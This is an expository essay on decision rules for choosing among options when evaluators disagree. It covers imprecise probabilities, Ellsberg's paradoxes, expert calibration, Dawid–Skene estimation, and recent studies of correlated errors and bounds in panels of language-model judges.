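# Decision rules for conflicting evaluators of unknown reliability

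## A choice between disagreeing evaluators

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options whose outcomes are uncertain. Its standard rule, expected-utility maximization, requires a probability for every outcome that matters. People seldom have these probabilities themselves, so they get them from an evaluator, which is any source that reports how probable or how good an outcome is, such as an expert, a laboratory test, a statistical model, or a panel. Choosing becomes difficult when two evaluators give very different numbers and nobody knows their reliability, meaning how accurate their reports are.

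Economists and statisticians have argued about cases of this kind for a century. In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished "risk", which numerical probabilities can express, from "uncertainty", which they cannot. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms seemed to abolish the distinction, since anyone whose choices obey them acts as if they assigned a probability to every event. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described choices that violate the axioms and that sensible people stand by even when told of the violation. Theorists have since proposed ways to merge conflicting reports into one probability, ways to work with a whole set of probabilities, and measures of likelihood that do not add up as probabilities do. These methods can recommend different actions to the same agent on the same evidence, as a small example shows.

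### Three options and two reports

An organization must decide what to do with a new system that may have a serious fault. If it deploys the system, it gains 10 when there is no fault and loses 90 when there is one. If it deploys with restrictions, such as fewer users or fewer functions, it gains 4 without a fault and loses 16 with one. If it holds the system back, it gets 0 either way. These numbers are utilities, so they already account for any dislike of risk.

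Write p for the probability of a fault. The expected utility of an option is the average of its payoffs, weighted by one probability distribution. For deploying, that is 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p. For restricting, it is 4(1 − p) − 16p, or 4 − 20p. Deploying and restricting tie where 10 − 100p = 4 − 20p, at p = 0.075, and restricting ties with holding back at p = 0.20. So deploying is best below 0.075, restricting is best between 0.075 and 0.20, and holding back is best above 0.20. (Deploying still beats holding back up to p = 0.10, but by then restricting beats both.)

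Evaluator A reports that the probability of a fault is 0.02. Evaluator B reports 0.30.

| Option | Expected payoff | If A is right (p = 0.02) | If B is right (p = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 − 100p | 8 | −20 |
| Deploy with restrictions | 4 − 20p | 3.6 | −2 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent who believes A deploys, and an agent who believes B holds back. Neither report favours restricting, although it comes second under both and falls short of the best option by at most 4.4. The disagreement makes the choice hard because the two break-even points lie between A's and B's reports. A wider disagreement would not matter if both reports led to the same choice. Reports of 0.25 and 0.60, for example, are further apart than 0.02 and 0.30, but both would lead the agent to hold back.

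### Keeping more than one probability

An agent that cannot defend a single value of p may keep every value it has not ruled out. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set of probability distributions a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee in which each member holds one probability function and the whole committee represents the agent's beliefs.

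Suppose the organization keeps every p from 0.02 to 0.30. Each option then has a range of expected utilities, whose smallest value is the option's lower expectation and whose largest is its upper expectation. These are −20 and 8 for deploying, −2 and 3.6 for restricting, and 0 and 0 for holding back. The probability of a fault ranges from 0.02 to 0.30, so the probability of no fault ranges from 0.70 to 0.98. The two lower probabilities, 0.02 and 0.70, add up to 0.72, whereas ordinary probabilities would add up to 1.

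The agent still needs a rule to get from the set to a choice. Gamma-maximin, a very cautious rule, picks the option with the highest lower expectation, which here is holding back.

The set includes values that nobody reported, such as 0.10 and 0.15. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a thesis on learning from repeated choices, defines a credal set as closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the lower expectation of any option, because expected utility is linear in p and so is lowest at one end of the interval. Kosoy concludes that the sets with and without the mixtures are equivalent for practical purposes. This is true for the worst-case rule that the thesis uses, but not for a rule that selects every option that is best under at least one member of the set. Restricting is best when p is from 0.075 to 0.20, so this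 second rule selects it if the set is the whole interval but not if the set contains only 0.02 and 0.30.

### Ellsberg's urns

Savage's theory builds on Frank Ramsey's idea that people's bets reveal their beliefs. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow thinks rain is more likely, and if all their bets satisfy Savage's axioms, an observer can infer their probabilities. Ellsberg looked for cases in which this inference fails because of ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probability distribution is right, as opposed to chance under a known distribution.

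His simplest case has two urns, each with 100 balls, some red and some black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the bettor does not know the mix in the other. A bettor who draws the colour named in the bet wins $100. People typically do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but most would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and would also rather bet on black from the known urn. If preferences reveal probabilities, the first choice implies that red has a chance below one half in the unknown urn and the second implies the same of black, yet the two chances must add up to 1.

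Kosoy restates the conflict in prices. Under any single probability q of red, a $100 bet on red is worth 100q and a $100 bet on black is worth 100(1 − q), so the two prices add up to $100. An agent whose credal set for red runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and who values each bet at its lower expectation, pays $40 for either bet alone. The same pricing distinguishes an agent with a credal set from a mere pessimist. An agent who simply believed evaluator B would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the system has a fault, and $70 for one worth $100 if it has none. An agent who keeps the whole interval from 0.02 to 0.30 and values each ticket at its worst case pays $2 and $70.

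Ellsberg's other case directly tests the axiom Savage called the sure-thing principle, under which an outcome on which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colors. The first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both, whatever the size of the prize. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle because the second pair of bets is the first pair with a win on yellow added to each bet.

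Comparing lower expectations does fit the pattern. Suppose the prize is worth 6 units of utility. The bet on red has an expected value of exactly 2, and the bet on black has one between 0 and 4. "Black or yellow" is worth exactly 4, and "red or yellow" between 2 and 6. The preferred bet has the higher minimum each time, 2 against 0 and 4 against 2. Comparing the worst payoffs would not explain the choices, because each of the four bets can pay either 0 or 6. Nor would it help to suppose that the bettor has a definite probability in the set but is unaware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Steele with observing that some member of the set would then have to produce the bettor's choices, and none does.

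Ellsberg gathered answers to his urn problems informally. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, or said they would, while Savage himself broke them and, on reflection, wanted to stand by his choices. Letting people first see a small sample from the unknown urn, such as one red ball and one black, made them a little less reluctant to bet on it but did not remove the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many laboratory subjects have since chosen the same way, but not all, and experiments by Binmore and colleagues in 2012 and by Voorhoeve and colleagues in 2016 suggest that the pattern is less common than its fame implies. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people are wary of bets because, in ordinary life, whoever offers one often has an edge, and that they bring this suspicion into the laboratory. A model with ordinary single probabilities can reproduce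 such behaviour. The urns therefore show that an orderly agent can depart from expected utility, but they do not settle whether it should.

Ellsberg held that ambiguity depends on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information", and that it can be high even where information is plentiful, if opinions conflict. So A and B may each have run ten thousand tests on the system, and the organization would still face ambiguity. In one respect the organization knows less than the bettor, who is certain that the urn holds between 0 and 60 black balls. The right probability of a fault may lie outside the interval from 0.02 to 0.30, because both evaluators may err in the same direction. If the organization adopts that interval, it is trusting that the two estimates bracket the right probability.

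### What the organization does not know

The organization still needs the probability of a fault, p. With a long enough record, it could estimate p without deciding which evaluator to believe. It would look up how often systems that A rated near 0.02 and B rated near 0.30 turned out to be faulty, and use that frequency as p.

Without such a record, the organization has to consider how reliable each evaluator is, for instance how often each one misses real faults and raises false alarms. Suppose A is optimistic, and one in ten of the systems it rates at 0.02 has a serious fault. Taken alone, the same report from A should now lead the organization to restrict instead of deploy, since at p = 0.10 restricting is worth 2 and deploying is worth 0.

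An agent that knew each evaluator's full record would still not know how their errors are related. Suppose each misses 10% of serious faults. If the misses are independent, both evaluators miss the same fault 1% of the time. If they work from the same data and share blind spots, the figure can reach 10%. If each catches whatever the other overlooks, it is zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when only p(X) and p(Y) are known, the probability of both X and Y lies between max{0, p(X) + p(Y) − 1} and min{p(X), p(Y)}. An agent that multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 assumes independence without evidence for or against it.

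Separating these gaps is useful because each requires different evidence. More tests of the system help estimate p. Comparing an evaluator's past reports with what happened helps estimate its reliability. Only cases that both evaluators judged can show whether they tend to be wrong together.

### One more probability, or a set

Until someone does that work, the organization has to decide how to handle its doubt about the evaluators' reliability. Some methods turn that doubt into one more probability, while others leave it as a set of possibilities.

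On the first view, which of the two reports to rely on is an unknown like any other. If the organization gives A's number and B's number equal chances of being the right one to use, the probability of a fault is 0.16, and restricting is best, with an expected payoff of 0.8. This is the simplest case of pooling, which combines several reported probabilities into one. The organization would deploy if its weight on B were below about 0.20 and hold back if it were above about 0.64. The recommendation therefore depends on a weight that nobody in this situation has good evidence for.

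On the second view, the decision-maker declines to assign the weight. Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that such a refusal need not come from confusion about one's own beliefs and may come from a clear judgement that the evidence does not warrant a number.

Ellsberg presented the dispute as a dialogue. A defender of Savage objects that the cautious agent counts the bad cases twice, since a best estimate already includes them at their proper weight. The cautious agent replies that he knows how little supports his best estimate. He would bet pennies on it, but when the stakes are high he also wants to know how much he might reasonably expect to lose. Ellsberg counted himself among the cautious but granted that their reasons were not "uniquely compelling".

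The two sides disagree about whether the same probability can justify different actions when it rests on different evidence. Suppose 16 of 100 closely similar systems had turned out faulty. That record also gives 0.16, but a defender of single probabilities can distinguish it from the 0.16 that comes from averaging A and B. One more case would hardly change the first figure, whereas learning that A overlooked a fault last year could change the second considerably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this difference but replies that it cannot justify preferring the better-supported bet. For a decision due today, both figures lead to restricting, and an agent that wants to be more cautious in the case of A and B has to depart from expected utility. An agent that keeps to expected utility may still treat the two cases differently by paying for another test before it decides.

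When an organization keeps a set, such as the interval from 0.02 to 0.30, its width is hard to interpret. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book shaped the field, tentatively took width as a sign of how little evidence an agent has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other would also produce a wide interval, though the agent then has plenty of evidence. The endpoints also need a defence, because they can change the decision. If the upper end drops from 0.30 to 0.19, the lower expectation of restricting rises from −2 to 0.2, and the cautious rule then picks restricting over holding back. The organization must therefore still decide how far to trust B, because it has to decide whether to include B's 0.30 in the set.

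## Estimating how reliable the evaluators are

How far to trust B is partly an empirical matter. The most direct check is to run the evaluator on cases whose true answers somebody already knows, such as old systems that engineers have since examined in full. If the evaluator's report is simply "fault" or "no fault", two numbers describe its record. Sensitivity is the share of faulty systems that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound systems that it clears. An evaluator that flags 80 of 100 faulty systems and clears 90 of 100 sound ones has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. (An evaluator that reports probabilities, as A and B do, has such a pair of numbers for every threshold above which the organization treats a report as a flag.)

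Neither number is the probability that a flagged system is faulty, because that also depends on how common faults are. Let f be the fault rate among comparable systems, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Some flags fall on faulty systems and some on sound ones, so the share of systems that the evaluator flags is

q = s·f + (1 − c)(1 − f).

Solving for f gives

f = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1),

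which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose the evaluator flags 20% of comparable systems. The formula gives f = 0.10/0.70, or about 0.143, and restricting is then the best option for a system that the evaluator has not yet examined. Once the evaluator has examined it, the probability of a fault is sf/q, about 0.57, if it flags the system, and (1 − s)f/(1 − q), about 0.036, if it clears it. The organization would hold back the flagged system and deploy the cleared one.

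### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Many experts estimate quantities instead of sorting cases into two classes, so sensitivity and specificity do not describe them. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a method for such experts in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The analyst asks each expert questions from the expert's field, to which the analyst knows the answers and the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives a median, a lower value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values divide the range into four parts. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers over many questions should fall into the four parts 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

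The calibration score measures how well the record fits that pattern. If o₁ to o₄ are the observed shares and e₁ to e₄ the expected ones, the analyst computes 2N·Σ oᵢ ln(oᵢ/eᵢ) for N questions and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For example, two experts might each answer ten questions. For the first expert, the true answers fall into the four parts 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, which gives a score of about 0.68. For the second, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers lie outside intervals that should contain nine in ten, and the score is about 0.002.

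An expert could avoid such misses by giving very wide intervals. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, as they do here, while information scores usually differ much less, so calibration largely determines the weights. If A and B had these two records and equal information scores, the better-calibrated evaluator would get more than 99% of the weight, so the organization would deploy if that evaluator was A and hold back if it was B.

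Such weights are useful only if past performance predicts performance on new questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 33 professional studies. They computed weights from 80% of each study's questions and checked them on the remaining 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. However, the advantage came from narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted combinations were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. An organization that stands to lose 90 if it deploys a faulty system might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated distribution. In 2008, Robert Clemen had tested a smaller group of studies by leaving out one question at a time, and found no clear advantage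 for performance weights on new questions.

### When nobody knows the true answers

Cooke's method works only when some answers are known. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate evaluators' error rates using only the pattern of their agreements and disagreements. Their data came from anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients.

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every case has a true state that nobody observes, and that every evaluator has an error table, which gives the probability of each report for each true state. With two states and two possible reports, the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity determine the whole table. The analyst starts by guessing the true state of each case, usually from the majority vote, and treats these guesses as correct to estimate the fault rate and every evaluator's error table. The analyst then uses these estimates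 to recompute the probability that each case is faulty, which gives more weight to evaluators with better tables. The analyst repeats the two steps, using the new probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the estimated fault rate at some stage is 0.30, and three evaluators each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. All three clear a system. If the system is faulty, all three have missed the fault, so the analyst multiplies 0.30 by 0.2³ and gets 0.0024. If the system is sound, the product is 0.70 × 0.9³, or 0.5103. The probability of a fault is 0.0024 / (0.0024 + 0.5103), or about 0.005, so the organization would deploy the system.

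Multiplying in this way assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent given the truth. When the system is faulty, one evaluator missing the fault does not make another more likely to miss it. If the three evaluators are copies of one another, their three clearances count as only one. The two products are then 0.30 × 0.2 and 0.70 × 0.9, the probability of a fault is about 0.087, and restricting becomes the best option.

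The analyst also needs independence to learn the error tables. Two evaluators can produce four possible pairs of reports. The shares of these pairs add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent numbers. The five unknowns are the fault rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. The analyst therefore could not tell from A's and B's reports alone which of them is reliable, however many systems both had judged. With a third evaluator, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, and under independence the equations have a solution. The analyst still has to assume that the evaluators do better than chance, because swapping the labels "fault" and "no fault" throughout would fit the data equally well.

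Even when there are enough equations to determine the evaluators' error rates, there may be too few cases to estimate them well. When evaluators rate on a scale of K points, each error table has K² cells, and a few hundred cases leave most of them nearly empty. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the table with K parameters per evaluator and compares this smaller model with Dawid–Skene, which uses the full table, on panels of five language models that rate texts. On 1,600 news summaries, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.556 for the smaller model and 0.555 for Dawid–Skene. On random subsets of 50 summaries, the smaller model reached 0.550, while Dawid–Skene fell to 0.529, hardly better than the plain average of the ratings at 0.526.

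Another approach uses an evaluator's consistency. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, have language models compare texts in pairs, then fit a model that ranks the texts and estimates each evaluator's reliability without human labels. The estimated reliabilities correlate strongly with how rarely an evaluator's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring the first text to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The method ranked texts better than averaging did, but a consistent evaluator isn't necessarily accurate. For example, the preferences of an evaluator that always chose the longer text would never form a cycle.

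### Errors that a panel shares

Developers often use a language model, known as a judge, to grade the outputs of other AI systems, because human grading is slow and expensive. A panel of judges is meant to even out their individual quirks. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, argue that independence is a poor assumption for these panels, because the models share training data, architectures, prompts and ways of failing.

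A simple formula shows how much this matters. If k judges' errors all have the same variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and that limit is 2 here.

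Measured correlations are in this region or somewhat below it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the effective number 2.18. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a higher effective number, 3.51, so their unanimous vote had the weight of three or four independent votes. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. Model family made a clear difference on one dataset, but the effective number there was still only 3.36.

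The effective number describes only the noise in the average vote. If all the judges lean the same way, the average does too, however large the panel. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a stronger result with an artificial example in which each judge, taken alone, flags half of the faulty items and half of the sound ones. The votes scatter on sound items, while on faulty items nearly all the judges cast the same vote, which is "sound" as often as "faulty". A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes and can use only the fault rate. If that rate is 0.30, the method errs on 30% of items even with infinitely many judges, while a method that measures how strongly the judges agree makes almost no errors once the panel is large. In a variant where each judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence treats a mistake shared by the whole panel as decisive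 evidence.

Their remedy is to estimate how strongly each pair of judges is linked, and it beat the classical methods on three real tasks with six judges. But the number of pairs grows quickly. Nine judges form 36 pairs, so there are 36 links to estimate, or 72 if the links differ between faulty and sound items.

Majority votes are often wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, report error rates from 19% to 37% on five benchmarks, including 34% for a panel of 17 judges on one of them. They also try to predict, without true answers, which verdicts to distrust. Their risk score rises when the panel is undecided, when a judge's confidence does not fit the other judges' votes, and when verdicts change after the two answers are swapped or the marking instructions are reworded. On a multiple-choice benchmark, 23% of all verdicts were wrong, compared with 6% in the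 half with the lowest risk scores. On the benchmark with 17 judges, the error rate was 34% overall and still about 20% in the lowest-risk half. An organization can use the score to decide which verdicts a person should check first, but not to estimate how often the rest are wrong.

Robust statistics offers some protection against a judge that fails badly, for example one that gives every answer top marks or returns a score of zero whenever its output is garbled. A single score, if extreme enough, can move an average arbitrarily far, so *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average with the geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the judges' scores is smallest. (With one score per judge, this is the ordinary median.) Its breakdown point is one half, so bad scores cannot move it arbitrarily far as long as they are a minority.

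In tests of 13 judges on three benchmarks, up to half of the scores were deliberately corrupted. The geometric median did about 19% better than the average when the corrupted scores looked plausible individually but not in combination, and orders of magnitude better when they were extreme values. When the judges' errors were ordinary noise around the truth, the average did better.

Suppose five evaluators put the probability of a fault at 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.30. Using the average, 0.138, leads to restricting, whereas using the median, 0.04, leads to deploying. The median is the better guide if the two high reports come from broken evaluators, but if the three low ones share a blind spot, it reproduces their mistake. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between failures on their panels, so a shared blind spot is a realistic worry. With only A and B, the median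 offers no protection, because one bad evaluator is half of the panel.

### Bounds instead of estimates

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without any assumption, such as independence, about how judges' errors are related, a panel's votes fit every fault rate from 0 to 1. The judges might produce the observed pattern of votes on faulty and sound items alike, in which case the votes contain no information about the fault rate. Collecting more votes does not rule this out. Assuming that faulty items get at least as many flags as sound ones does not help either, because the numbers could be equal.

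Outside evidence about the error rates helps even if it is inexact. Suppose a sample with known answers shows that a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. If the judge flags a share q of all items, Chen and colleagues show that the fault rate lies between (q + b − 1)/b and q/a, with these limits cut off at 0 and 1. With several judges, the analyst computes an interval for each and keeps the range that all the intervals share, without assuming anything about how the judges' errors are related.

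Suppose an organization knows only that the evaluator from the earlier example, which flags 20% of systems, has a sensitivity of at least 0.70 and a specificity of at least 0.85. The fault rate then lies between 0.05/0.85 = 0.059 and 0.20/0.70 = 0.286. If the organization also knows upper limits, so that sensitivity lies in 0.70–0.90 and specificity in 0.85–0.95, the range narrows. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a minimum of 0.05/0.75 = 0.067, at a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and a maximum of 0.15/0.65 = 0.231, at a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95.

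This interval excludes both A's 0.02 and B's 0.30 as fault rates for comparable systems, although either evaluator may know something particular about the system in question. The interval does not settle the decision, because deploying is best at 0.067, restricting in the middle, and holding back at 0.231. Better knowledge of the specificity would help most. If the organization knew that it was exactly 0.90, the interval would shrink to 0.125–0.167 and restricting would be best throughout. Knowing that the sensitivity was exactly 0.80 would shrink it only to 0.077–0.200. Specificity is also easier to measure, because measuring it requires sound systems and most systems are sound.

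The evaluator's report on the particular system can matter more than any of this. Across the same ranges of sensitivity and specificity, the probability that a flagged system has a fault is between 0.30 and 0.81. Holding back is the best choice throughout that range, so the organization can act without a more precise estimate. For a cleared system, the probability is between 0.008 and 0.087, which leaves open whether to deploy or restrict it.

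Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,000 chatbot responses, 65% of which experts had labeled toxic. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, all now several generations old. GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871, which put the toxicity rate between 0.497 and 0.707. Claude-2 detected only about a third of the toxic responses, and its interval of 0.156 to 0.789 did not narrow that range. The combined interval, allowing for sampling error in the error rates, was 0.468 to 0.744.

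The analysts could compute these figures because they knew which judge had cast which vote. When they used only the number of votes for each response, the interval before allowing for sampling error was nearly twice as wide, at 0.348–0.731. For a larger set of 28,194 responses, they had only vote counts, and the interval's upper limit was 1. An organization that may later want to know how reliable its evaluators are should therefore store each evaluator's report separately.

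### Making the most of a few true answers

These bounds depend on a sample with known answers, and such samples are usually small. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of items labelled by both people and a judge with a much larger set labelled only by the judge. It uses maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity), choosing the values that together make all the labels most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood can give implausible error rates when human labels are scarce, so the method restricts the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate each to a 75% credible interval computed from the human labels.

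For example, if people find 20 faulty systems and the judge flagged 16 of them, this method limits the judge's sensitivity to between about 0.67 and 0.87. Shen and colleagues report mean squared errors up to about 9% lower than those of comparable methods. A refined version, which estimates separate error rates for items the judge was more and less confident about, did up to about 30% better than the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were the fewest human labels.

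The method returns one failure rate instead of an interval, which is convenient for an agent that maximizes expected utility. But a 75% interval has a nominal one-in-four chance of missing the true error rate, in which case the estimate is biased. Shen and colleagues accept this bias because the estimate varies less from sample to sample. That tradeoff is worthwhile on average over many evaluations, but an organization making a single high-stakes decision may prefer to keep the whole interval.

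Known answers can also help decide whether to drop weak evaluators. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with their five most accurate members on four benchmarks. Li used half of the items to calibrate each panel, which meant learning how its votes translate into probabilities, and tested the result on the other half. The full panel had the lower log loss, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, on all four benchmarks. In the clearest case the losses were 0.006 and 0.013, which correspond to typical probabilities of 99.4% and 98.7% on the right answer, so the gain is small in absolute terms. Without calibration, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy.

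Weak evaluators can help because a known bias is informative. When two answers are possible, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, since the analyst can reverse its votes. A judge's dissent can also indicate that an item is difficult. Li's proofs assume independent errors, although the advantage persisted in tests that removed near-duplicate judges from the same model family. The organization should therefore not discard B just because its record is worse than A's. If B consistently overstates the risk, a long enough record would show how far to correct its estimate of 0.30.

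### Error rates from another population

A record of this kind describes the evaluator's performance on the cases in the record. Sensitivity is an average over kinds of fault, so it can change with the mix of faults even if the evaluator stays the same. For example, if an evaluator catches 90% of coding errors and 30% of design errors, its sensitivity is 0.80 when five in six faults are coding errors and the rest are design errors, but 0.50 when only one in three is a coding error.

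An evaluator's error rates, like a program's failure rate, mean little without the distribution of inputs they apply to. Software engineers have long dealt with this problem, since a program may rarely fail for one group of users and often for another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the engineers' concept of an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system receives in actual use.

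Applying an old record to a new population can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the organization measured a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 on older systems. In the new systems, the true fault rate is 0.25 and the sensitivity has fallen to 0.50. The evaluator flags half of the faulty systems and a tenth of the sound ones, which is again 20% of all systems. Using its old correction, the organization estimates a fault rate of 0.143 and restricts, but at the true rate of 0.25 it should hold back. Even the cautious interval from 0.067 to 0.231 excludes the true rate, because the organization assumed a sensitivity of at least 0.70 when calculating it.

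*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a general formula for this mistake. If the old rates are s and c and the new ones are s′ and c′, the estimate of f is off by [f(s′ − s) + (1 − f)(c − c′)] / (s + c − 1). Here that is −0.107, the gap between 0.25 and 0.143. The paper discloses that an AI system drafted or edited all its sections, including the proofs, and that the authors checked them, but this formula is easy to verify by hand. The paper also cites an earlier analysis, which it did not rerun, of three judges that graded AI agents on web tasks. Their sensitivity to success was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of runs and between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest.

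The best remedy is to have people examine a random sample of the new population and measure the error rates again. If that is too expensive, the organization can use the old record to estimate a separate error rate for each kind of fault and weight these rates by the mix it now expects, provided the record contains enough cases of each kind. Neither method works for a system that is the first of its kind, because there is no population to sample and no record of similar faults. The organization then has to set the ranges for sensitivity and specificity by judgement and make them wide enough to allow for faults the evaluators have never encountered.

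## Combining the reports into one probability

An organization that maximizes expected utility can use even rough knowledge of its evaluators' error rates. It treats each report as evidence, as a doctor treats a test result, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a fault. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) offered the first theory of expert advice wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. The review *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this use of Bayes' rule "supra Bayesian" and contrasts it with pooling.

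### Reports as evidence

An event with probability p has odds p/(1 − p). If a and b are the two reports, Bayes' rule in odds form is

odds of a fault given a and b = prior odds × P(a, b | fault) / P(a, b | no fault).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It should account for everything the organization suspects about its evaluators, such as missed faults, habitual optimism or shared data. The organization does not have to assume that any report is accurate.

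The calculation is easiest if both evaluators are calibrated, started from the same prior, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. A's odds are then the prior odds times A's likelihood ratio, and likewise for B, so

combined odds = (A's odds × B's odds) / prior odds.

A's 0.02 corresponds to odds of 0.0204 and B's 0.30 to odds of 0.429. The product of these odds is 0.00875. With a prior of 0.10, the combined probability is 0.073, and deploying narrowly beats restricting by 2.7 to 2.5. With a prior of 0.05, the combined probability is 0.14, and restricting is best. With a prior of 0.01, it is 0.46, and the organization holds back.

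A lower prior makes a fault more probable because, with the reports fixed, it implies that the evaluators' evidence pointed more towards a fault. If they started from 0.10, A found strong evidence against a fault and B found somewhat weaker evidence for one. If they started from 0.01, even A's 0.02 means that A found evidence for a fault. The organization should deploy if the shared prior was above about 0.097 and hold back if it was below about 0.034. If both evaluators started from the fault rate among comparable systems, which the earlier bounds put between 0.067 and 0.231, the combined probability is between 0.028 and 0.109. That rules out holding back but not restricting or deploying.

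The same calculation can include doubt about reliability. Suppose the prior is 0.10 and each evaluator works properly with probability r. Otherwise, it produces the same mix of reports, but they are unrelated to the truth. Bayes' rule then replaces a report x with r·x + (1 − r)·0.10, which pulls it towards the prior. If r is 0.9 for both evaluators, the reports become 0.028 and 0.28, and the combined probability rises from 0.073 to 0.092, so the organization now restricts. The disagreement also lowers the probability that both evaluators work from 0.81 to 0.78, because two working evaluators would produce this pair of reports less often than a pair with at least one broken evaluator would.

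This is a strong case for expected utility. The organization needs no special rule for ambiguity, because the likelihood ratio can account for every doubt about an evaluator. Anyone who disputes the answer also has to identify which number should change.

The likelihood ratio is hard to write down. *Combining Expert Judgments* (Morris, 1977) proposed a shortcut in which the decision-maker multiplies a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own prior probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a prior of 0.10 and A's report of 0.02, this gives about 0.002. That is right if A started from even odds and reported only what its own evidence showed. If A had already allowed for a base rate of 0.10, the shortcut counts the base rate twice. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that the rule gives decision-makers no way to express how their own assessment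 depends on the expert's, and that calibrating the expert properly requires the same task Morris hoped to avoid.

Dependence between the evaluators matters at least as much. If one evaluator has seen everything the other has seen and more, the organization should ignore the other and use the better-informed evaluator's probability, which is 0.02 for A and 0.30 for B.

### What Savage and Wald proved

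Under Savage's theorem, an agent who obeys his axioms has a single probability for every event, including the event that A is broken. The theorem does not determine what these probabilities should be. An organization with a prior of 0.10 and one with a prior of 0.01 can both satisfy every axiom, although one deploys and the other holds back. The theorem also will not persuade anyone who rejects one of its axioms, as Ellsberg's bettors reject the sure-thing principle.

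In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald instead compared plans, which specify what to do after each possible report, by their expected payoff in each state of the world. A plan is inadmissible if some other plan does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wald's complete-class theorem shows that, with finitely many states and under mild technical conditions, every admissible plan maximizes expected utility for some prior.

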